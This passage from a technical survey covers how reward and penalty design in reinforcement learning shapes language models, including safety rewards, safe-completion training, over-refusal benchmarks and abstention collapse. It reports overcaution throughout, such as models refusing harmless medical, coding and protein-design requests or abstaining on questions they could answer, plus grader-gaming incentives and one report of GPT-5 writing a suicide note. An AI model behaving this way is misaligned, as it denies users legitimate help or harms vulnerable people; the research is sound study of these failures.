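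However, dropping the penalised samples reduced average performance by 1.3% compared with GRPO in full training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) advises against dropping them and recommends weakening the penalty only on the tokens that do the harm. Deng, Ren and their co-workers weaken it on the tokens in wrong responses that most reduce the probability of correct responses, and their method outperformed plain GRPO on models of up to 3 billion parameters. *ResRL* (2026) similarly penalises only the part of a wrong response's internal representation that correct responses do not share.

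The damage can also build up over a long training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions with a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120, rewards kept rising while the probability of correct responses slowly fell. The probability then dropped sharply, the updates grew out of control and training collapsed.

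Search results contain text that the policy would not have written itself, which makes the policy less certain of what to write next. Its wrong answers therefore contain many unlikely tokens, and penalties affect those tokens most. GRPO also penalised good searches within wrong answers. By training step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers had found the same documents as a correct response.

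The proposed remedy adds a penalty term only when an update lowers the probability of an action it should have preserved, and only on the tokens responsible for the drop. It prevented the collapse and improved average results over plain GRPO by 45.2% on a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% on a 7-billion-parameter one. Part of this improvement is due to the baseline's poor performance after it collapsed.

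## Rewarding helpfulness while penalising unsafe answers

A program can check most maths and coding answers, but it can't reliably check whether a chat model's answer is helpful or dangerous. In safety training, both the reward and the penalty therefore usually come from graders. The model being trained can also easily avoid the penalty by refusing to answer. Developers have spent several years trying to make models safe without teaching them to refuse too much.

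### Early systems, 2022 to 2024

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an assistant trained on two kinds of human comparison. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. In conversations where they tried to provoke the model, they picked the more harmful response, and training treated the other as better. A single reward model learned from both kinds of comparison. Crowdworkers often treated evasive replies to provocative questions as harmless, so the assistant learned to give them and could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Later that year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model that applied written principles. The method favoured replies that explained an objection.

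DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot from September 2022, using separate scores for helpfulness and safety. One model predicted which response people would prefer, another estimated whether a response broke any of 23 rules, and training combined the scores. When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, it did so 8% of the time, about a third as often as the model DeepMind started from. It still showed social biases that the rules did not cover.

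When training Llama 2 (2023), Meta used a safety score as the reward if it had marked the prompt as risky or if the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and a helpfulness score otherwise. Unlike a strict gate, this rule still ranks unsafe responses by how unsafe they are, so the policy can improve gradually. Meta found that needless refusals were rare on ordinary prompts but much more common on harmless prompts containing alarming words.

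Safe RLHF, the constraint method from the same year, had annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, so they could mark a response as both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on its test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%, while helpfulness improved. However, the method still allowed very safe responses to offset harmful ones.

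OpenAI's rule-based rewards split the safety policy into small statements about a response, such as whether it apologises or judges the user. Yuan and colleagues describe this as the method developed for GPT-4. A language model graded responses on each statement, and training added a weighted sum of the grades to a helpfulness score. The method scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety with avoiding needless refusals, while training on human safety labels scored 91.7, partly because it made the model refuse too often.

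### How safe-completion training works

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either answer fully or decline. Yuan and colleagues show how much this decision can depend on wording. When asked for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance, OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, worked out the figures. But it refused in one line when the request for the same information began by asking how to light the compound at a distance.

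Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the model's answer. Given a neutrally worded request for figures, GPT-5 declined to provide them but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

The training has two stages. For the supervised stage, a reasoning model sees a prompt together with the written policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. It writes out its reasoning and chooses one of three kinds of response:

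- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail;
- a refusal that briefly explains itself and suggests alternatives.

A judge model removes unsafe examples. The model being trained gets the remaining examples but not the written policy, so it has to learn the rules from the examples.

In the reinforcement learning stage, two graders read the prompt and the final response. The safety grader checks the response against the content policy, and the helpfulness grader gives a single score, which is high if the response is either directly or indirectly helpful. A response is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example by clearly explaining a refusal or offering a useful alternative. Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores.

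A reward for refusing correctly would give the same score to a bare refusal and a refusal with useful alternatives. Safe-completion training gives the second a higher reward. Suppose three responses to a criminal request are a full violation, a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05, and a refusal with good alternatives that scores 0.6. Their rewards are 0, 0.05 and 0.6. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, which is about 0.22, so the bare refusal would become less likely even though it broke no rule. The same incentive could teach a model to add generic, unhelpful suggestions unless the grader can recognise them.

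OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Its earlier policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse requests that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A response now counts as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but step-by-step guidance is not. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

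### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models used a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. One model had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. This comparison tests the whole method fairly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the supervised examples also differed.

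The production models compared were o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the comparison is weaker evidence of what caused any improvement.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the user's intent as benign, dual-use (possibly legitimate but open to misuse) or malicious. It also judged whether each response was safe, and rated safe responses from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and unsafe ones by the severity of the harm they could cause. The table compares the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained one.

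| Pair | Requests | Safety | Helpfulness of safe answers | Severity of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Fewer moderate |
| Controlled | Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | Fewer moderate |
| Controlled | Malicious | Similar | Over 1 point higher | Fewer high |
| Production | Benign | Higher | Higher | Fewer moderate |
| Production | Dual-use | 9 percentage points higher | Higher | Fewer moderate |
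| Production | Malicious | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher | Fewer high |

The gain on dual-use requests in the controlled pair is the best evidence for the method, because the method was designed for those requests. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild.

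The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks. The grading scale gives 1 point to a bare refusal, 2 to a refusal with some safety education, and 3 to a refusal with concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal. Safe-completion training rewards almost the same features, so a model could gain a full point just by refusing more politely and informatively.

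On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among the production models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers.

OpenAI also had people compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which response or seeing OpenAI's policy.

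| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers confirmed the pattern using their own standards, so their results are more convincing than the automatic grades. Still, OpenAI chose the prompts, recruited the reviewers and designed the automatic graders. Safety scores depend heavily on the choice of grader. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which responses were needless refusals (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on harmful compliance in borderline responses (0.36). Dual-use requests produce many borderline responses, so another company's grader might have measured quite different gains in safety.

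### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. An example is a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. It is the typical failure of a heavy safety penalty. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 point if the request is harmless and loses λ points if it is harmful, while a refusal earns 0. If the policy gives the request a probability q of being harmful, refusing pays whenever

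q > 1 / (1 + λ)

The policy should refuse when the probability of harm is above 50% if λ = 1, or above 10% if λ = 9.

A model can also misjudge q because it has learned to react to surface features. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the phrases and ideas that models associated with refusal, and found that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer in meaning to these triggers. Training on harmless examples that resembled the triggers substantially reduced over-refusal without weakening the models' resistance to attacks.

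A direct test of the reward's role comes from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts in two ways. The guard-only reward was 1 if a safety classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward also used a helpfulness score q from another model:

- for unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer, r = min(−10, q);
- for a refusal, r = min(−5, q);
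- for anything else, r = q.

An unsafe response therefore scores at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. The policy scores highest with a safe reply that engages with the request. The table gives results with and without the model's extended thinking. WildGuard is a separate safety classifier, and the larger judge is a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a general test of response quality.

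| Mode | Training | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (larger judge) | Refusals | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| | Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking | None | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| | Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The model learned to refuse nearly everything when trained with the guard-only reward, and the hybrid reward prevented this. The Qwen Team doesn't specify whether the refusal rates cover the test set's 2,000 harmful prompts, its 210 harmless ones or both. If they cover both, the guard-only model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts in non-thinking mode.

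The hybrid reward also had drawbacks. The larger judge classified 13.5% of the non-thinking model's responses as unsafe, compared with only 1.9% for WildGuard. In thinking mode, the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

A safety-only reward does not always lead to blanket refusal. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), training with only a guard model's score made every model except the smallest more helpful on harmless prompts. The Qwen experiment was particularly prone to collapse because it trained only on harmful prompts, for which a refusal always earned the maximum reward.

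Developers can counter this by mixing in harmless prompts and rewarding helpful answers to them. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a safety reward for harmful prompts and a general quality reward for harmless and ambiguous ones. This balanced safety and refusals better than using one preference score for all prompts.

The balance between rewards and penalties matters. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a model that can ask clarifying questions about images and text, using a reward for safety and a penalty for refusing harmless inputs. When the two had about equal weight, the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe answers. The final version gave the safety reward a much larger weight. A reward for short conversations also had to be small, because in earlier designs it had discouraged clarifying questions in risky cases.

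### Rewarding unsafe reasoning but safe answers

Reasoning before answering only partly reduces over-refusal, although it should help a model distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely considered how the requests might be carried out, and when their reasoning did become harmful, their answers tended to as well. Kim and Kumar conclude that the reasoning often only confirms a decision the model has already made.

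Their method rewards harmful exploration in the reasoning and safety in the answer. For harmful prompts, the two rewards are

reasoning: min(harmfulness, 0.3)

answer: 1 − harmfulness

The cap of 0.3 is meant to stop the policy from making its reasoning ever more harmful. For harmless prompts, the reward is helpfulness. When Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the total to every token, the reasoning became far more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response made training stable.

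The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among the open models of similar size tested. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the earlier method of separate rewards. However, the model's reasoning can contain dangerous material, so developers would need to hide it from users.

### How common over-refusal is

Among current models, the safer ones often refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' refusal rates on harmful prompts and on harmless borderline ones. Needless refusals were most common for requests about hate and discrimination, averaging 16.3%, compared with 3.3% for illegal activities.

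The correlation disappears in some settings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions to a care robot. They refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and this rate was not significantly correlated with how often they carried out harmful ones. A plausible reason is that ordinary instructions to a robot are easier to recognise as harmless than prompts designed to look suspicious. The trade-off seems strongest where models have difficulty telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

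Refusal counts can also include prompts that the model never saw, because companies often place a separate classifier in front of a model to block some prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a set of difficult but harmless prompts. The classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. About three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and changing the model's reward would not reduce that share of the refusals.

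In medicine, refusing to answer can cause harm. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has ten days of a sedative left and no doctor willing to renew it. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus told the patient about the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but refused in all five attempts to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time. Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, where doctors order needless tests because the law punishes only omissions. A reward that heavily penalises dangerous advice but barely penalises withholding advice makes refusal the best choice for an uncertain model.

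The explanation fits the behaviour, but Gringras didn't observe any model's training. The measurements also depend heavily on the grader. A second AI judge found no harmful omission in 87% of the responses where the stricter evaluation had found one, and physicians agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras attributes the difference to the second judge's rubric, which rates a refusal as nearly harmless if it refers the user to accessible help.

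### Independent tests of GPT-5 and its successors

Outside researchers have tested the released GPT-5 models, but these tests cannot separate the effect of the reward from other changes, and most compare GPT-5 with models other than o3. The results on over-refusal are mixed.

In the care-robot test, GPT-5 was among the models least likely to carry out harmful instructions, and it did not refuse unusually often. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked models to describe images containing the text of a harmful request. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time and GPT-5 only 2.8%. By their standard, a safe completion should describe the image and warn about the text, but GPT-5 did both in just 2.2% of cases. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did so in 12.9%. GPT-5 had mostly replaced refusals with descriptions without warnings, which is a modest risk when the image contains only a request and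 no instructions.

The result was less favourable on health questions. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on prompts classed as harmless that at least ten of the models had refused. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of them, compared with 60.3% for o4-mini and 48.2% for GPT-4.1. Because the prompts were selected for having been refused, all these rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary health questions. Some of the prompts also may not be harmless, such as one that asks how to alter the colours in skin images to support an "illusory" story about a mole.

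Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can misclassify the responses that safe-completion training encourages, such as one that begins with an apology and then gives useful guidance. In the study that tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 20.9% when a judge read the whole responses. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same problem, since GPT-5 had high rates of both refusals and safe completions.

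A later model refused many legitimate biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, and the prompts in each set differ mainly in the biological risk of the target. The table shows refusal rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
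| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Both models refused every prompt in a separate set that asked for clearly harmful help. GPT-5.5 was only slightly stricter than Grok on dual-use work, but it also refused most of the harmless work. Safe-completion training was supposed to reduce this kind of failure. But Weidener and colleagues tested the deployed systems, so OpenAI's filters may have caused some of the refusals.

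Another test found too little caution. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and similar topics. GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 of them, Futurism reported, and GPT-4o did so for 52, according to press coverage republished by PSL Hub, a patient safety site. GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note addressed to parents and listed methods of self-harm, while GPT-4o declined both requests.

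The gap of 11 responses could be largely due to chance, and OpenAI used a different model from GPT-4o as its baseline. The examples are still concerning, because a grader that checks for policy violations may approve an answer that is dangerous for a particular user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an update on 3 October 2025, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, to help ChatGPT recognise and support people in distress. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

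## Penalising wrong answers while allowing "I don't know"

A model can also decline a harmless question because it doesn't know the answer, which is a different decision from refusing an unsafe request. Declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", is called abstention. Language models often make something up instead, and researchers call such a confident falsehood a hallucination. Penalising wrong answers can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but it can also teach the model to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it can answer.

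### When answering pays

The usual rule gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected reward for answering is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Since abstaining earns 0, answering pays when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1 and about 0.82 for λ = 4.5. Developers who want answers only when the model is at least 90% sure would set λ = 9.

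With λ = 0, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep hallucinating partly because training and benchmarks grade them this way. They recommend penalising errors, giving abstentions partial or no credit, and stating the penalty in the question. For the four-option question, any λ above one third makes a blind guess lose points on average.

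Researchers put the three rewards on different scales, but the threshold is always

(r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_wrong)

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule at λ = 1, called a ternary reward, with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. The binary reward gives both −1, as it does whenever no rollout is correct, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The ternary reward gives them 0 and −1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1, so abstaining becomes more likely.

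When some rollouts are correct, the binary reward penalises abstentions as heavily as errors, and in Wei and colleagues' runs abstentions soon almost disappeared. Under the ternary reward, the group's mean is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention's advantage is therefore positive if wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative if the reverse is true, which matches the threshold of 0.5.

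They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the ternary reward cut Llama-3.1-8B's hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. The binary reward cut hallucinations only to 39.5% but raised accuracy more, to 60.3%. The model abstained on the remaining questions. The table shows averages over all four benchmarks.

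| Model | Documents | Untrained: correct | Wrong | Binary: correct | Wrong | Ternary: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 37.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7% | 61.4% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

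Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points and hallucinations by 29 to 58 points. It raised average accuracy above the untrained model's in only one of the four settings. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on more than two thirds of the questions. On the hardest benchmark, MuSiQue, it abstained on 91% and gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before training.

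Many of the abstentions were appropriate. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary-trained Llama model abstained on 84.5% and hallucinated on the other 15.5%. The binary-trained model hallucinated on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
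|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the best truthfulness score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But that score follows the same rule as training with a reward of 0, so the model trained that way had an advantage. If the evaluation also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2.

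### Collapse into abstention

Other researchers have found the ternary reward much less reliable. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used it to train the same two base models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Llama's accuracy dropped early in training at every batch size they tried. With the smallest batches, of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything, so every rollout earned 0 and learning stopped.

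Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap, and it resembles the inaction trap that Li and Shi found in agents. Early in training, most groups that mixed abstentions with answers contained no correct answer. In these groups, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, even if the difference is tiny.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, saw a more extreme case in a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. An ideal policy would abstain only when its chance of answering correctly was below 5%, but the trained model abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. With no reward for abstaining, a model trained the same way answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

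Zhang and colleagues point out that abstaining is much easier than searching in several steps. When the model first learned from 5,000 example searches, even a reward of 0.2 led it to abstain on only 23.9% of questions. The threshold formula describes the best policy for a model whose abilities are fixed, but early in reinforcement learning a model can learn to abstain before it learns to succeed.

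### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to its starting model, which usually answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it fails here. They treat the start of each response as a choice between answering, with probability a, and abstaining. A logit v determines that probability:

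a = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The expected reward on a question is a · m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected reward for answering it. With the KL penalty included, training moves v in proportion to

a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting model's logit and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back towards the starting model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model approaches constant abstention, the reward gradient and the pull of the KL penalty vanish together.

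If the model had a separate logit for each question, this would do little harm. On questions where answering pays, m is positive and v would rise. Che and colleagues show that collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average q is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The decision to answer depends on a signal with a limited range that all questions share, so making the model less likely to answer hard questions also affects easy ones.
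- Abstaining is an action that the policy can choose during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

Suppose λ is 4.5, and the model has a 25% chance of being right on 80% of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725, so a model that answers everything averages about −2.36. As it stops answering, its average reward rises towards zero, and the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The reward curve looks like steady progress, even though the model has stopped answering questions that it almost always gets right. The best possible policy, which answers only the easy questions, would average just 0.145, so it is hard to tell from the final reward that anything is wrong.

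The KL penalty for total abstention is limited. If the starting model answered 88% of questions and abstained on the rest, the divergence is −log 0.12, or about 2.1. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is less than 0.1 points, while the model in this example gains about 2 points by abstaining. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy, would make the penalty for total abstention infinite, but standard training does not do this.

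### Testing the explanation

Che and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They restricted the first token to two choices, one that began an answer and one that abstained, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer. About 80% of the training questions were hard for the model and 20% were easy, and the penalty set the threshold at about 0.82.

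The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. By the final step, 8,000, it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering easy questions then stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the collapse spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 10⁻⁹. The control's reward gradient at the same step was 108.

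A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, even though the model initially answered only about half of the questions it could get right. Its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 updates and then recovered. By the end, the median probability of answering an easy question was back to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still left many of them unanswered. The theory predicts that a model can recover once it learns to separate easy questions from hard ones, but that this may take far longer than most training runs.

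These experiments show that the mechanism works in real language models, but not how often it occurs in practice. Che and colleagues chose questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they did not test abstentions written in the model's own words. Question sets like this may be common, however. On AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that scores answers +1, −1 or 0, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025.

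### How normalisation replaces the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel a penalty weight, also changes how the model learns to abstain. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The rewards are seven zeros and −λ, so the mean is −λ/8, and the wrong answer is 7λ/8 below it. The standard deviation is

σ = √[(7 · (λ/8)² + (7λ/8)²) / 8] = λ√7 / 8

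The wrong answer's advantage is therefore

(−7λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The λ cancels out, whereas without the division the advantage would be −0.875 for λ = 1 and about −3.94 for λ = 4.5.

If the single answer is correct, its advantage is +√7. When answers are rare enough that a group seldom contains more than one, the average push towards answering is therefore proportional to

q√7 − (1 − q)√7 = (2q − 1)√7

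This is positive whenever q is above 0.5, so the algorithm behaves as if λ were 1, whatever value the developers chose. With λ = 4.5, it encourages the model to answer when it is between 50% and 82% sure, although the rule is meant to discourage those answers.

When the model answers more often, the intended threshold applies again, and the push on these questions reverses. If the model could treat each question separately, its answer rate on these questions would settle at a level that depends on the group size, on the order of one answer per group. Discarding tied groups and sampling new ones, as *DAPO* does, doesn't help, because Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected effect of the reward per rollout unchanged.

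*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about the division while investigating another failure. Wu and colleagues had tried to train one model to follow a confidence target p stated in the prompt, with a penalty of p/(1 − p) for wrong answers, but the target had almost no effect on how often the model hallucinated. He, He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division removed nearly all the information about the size of the penalty.

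Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. A target of 0.9 then produces a penalty of 9, so RLEC also gradually scales down the rewards for high targets during training. With Qwen3-4B, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the model abstained about equally often at every target.

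The model responds to the target but doesn't always meet it, since 81% is well short of 90%. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. The model got less than 5% of them right when it had to answer. Che and colleagues' language-model runs also collapsed without the division, so leaving it out doesn't prevent collapse.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues argue that TruthRL's success is consistent with their theory. TruthRL already sets the penalty λ to 1, so replacing it with an effective value of 1 changes nothing. Its training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with documents, that answering all of them did not lose points.

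Results from several teams allow a rough check. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. The table combines its results with those of Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, all for λ = 1. The starting score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, measured before training with the model already able to abstain.

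| Study | Model and questions | Starting score | Correct, before and after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, medical | +38.1 | 65.4% → 55.7% | 16.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | +10.6 | 49.0% → 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | +5.3 | 48.8% → 56.6% | 24.0% |
| Jha and colleagues | Granite-2B, medical | −3.8 | 44.8% → 15.0% | 78.0% |
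| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | −4.4 | 40.1% → 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | −16.6 | 38.7% → 34.9% | 53.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | −17.4 | 30.6% → 24.9% | 66.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | −21.5 | 23.0% → 11.9% | 83.0% |

Models with a positive starting score abstained on less than a third of the questions, and those with a negative starting score abstained on 45% or more. This fits the theory, but a well-calibrated model would also abstain more often on harder questions. The loss of correct answers is better evidence of excessive caution, and it was severe for Granite-2B and for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. None of the runs in the table ended in total abstention, so a negative starting score doesn't guarantee that outcome within a normal training run.

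Jha and colleagues' other runs with Granite-2B provide a cleaner comparison, because only the reward for abstaining changed. The model was right 46.8% of the time when it couldn't abstain. A reward of −0.25 puts the threshold for answering at 0.375, below that accuracy, and the trained model abstained on 7% of questions. A reward of 0 raises the threshold to 0.5, just above that accuracy, and the model abstained on 78%. At a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, but these differences are too large to be due to sampling error.

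A model can also fail to learn to abstain. On open-ended maths problems, Granite-2B abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 never taught it to abstain, because it hardly ever sampled an abstention that could be reinforced.

### Rewards that vary by question

Several methods adjust the reward for abstaining according to how difficult the question is for the model. KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, judges difficulty from the group of rollouts for each question. Abstentions earn −1, the same as wrong answers, if at least one rollout in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which prevents groups without correct answers from pushing the model towards abstention. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

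| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

KARL recovered many of the correct answers that the ternary reward had lost, but it also brought back wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gave KARL a higher score than the ternary reward on Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but a lower one on Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). KARL did better on both models by Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, which penalises frequent abstention.

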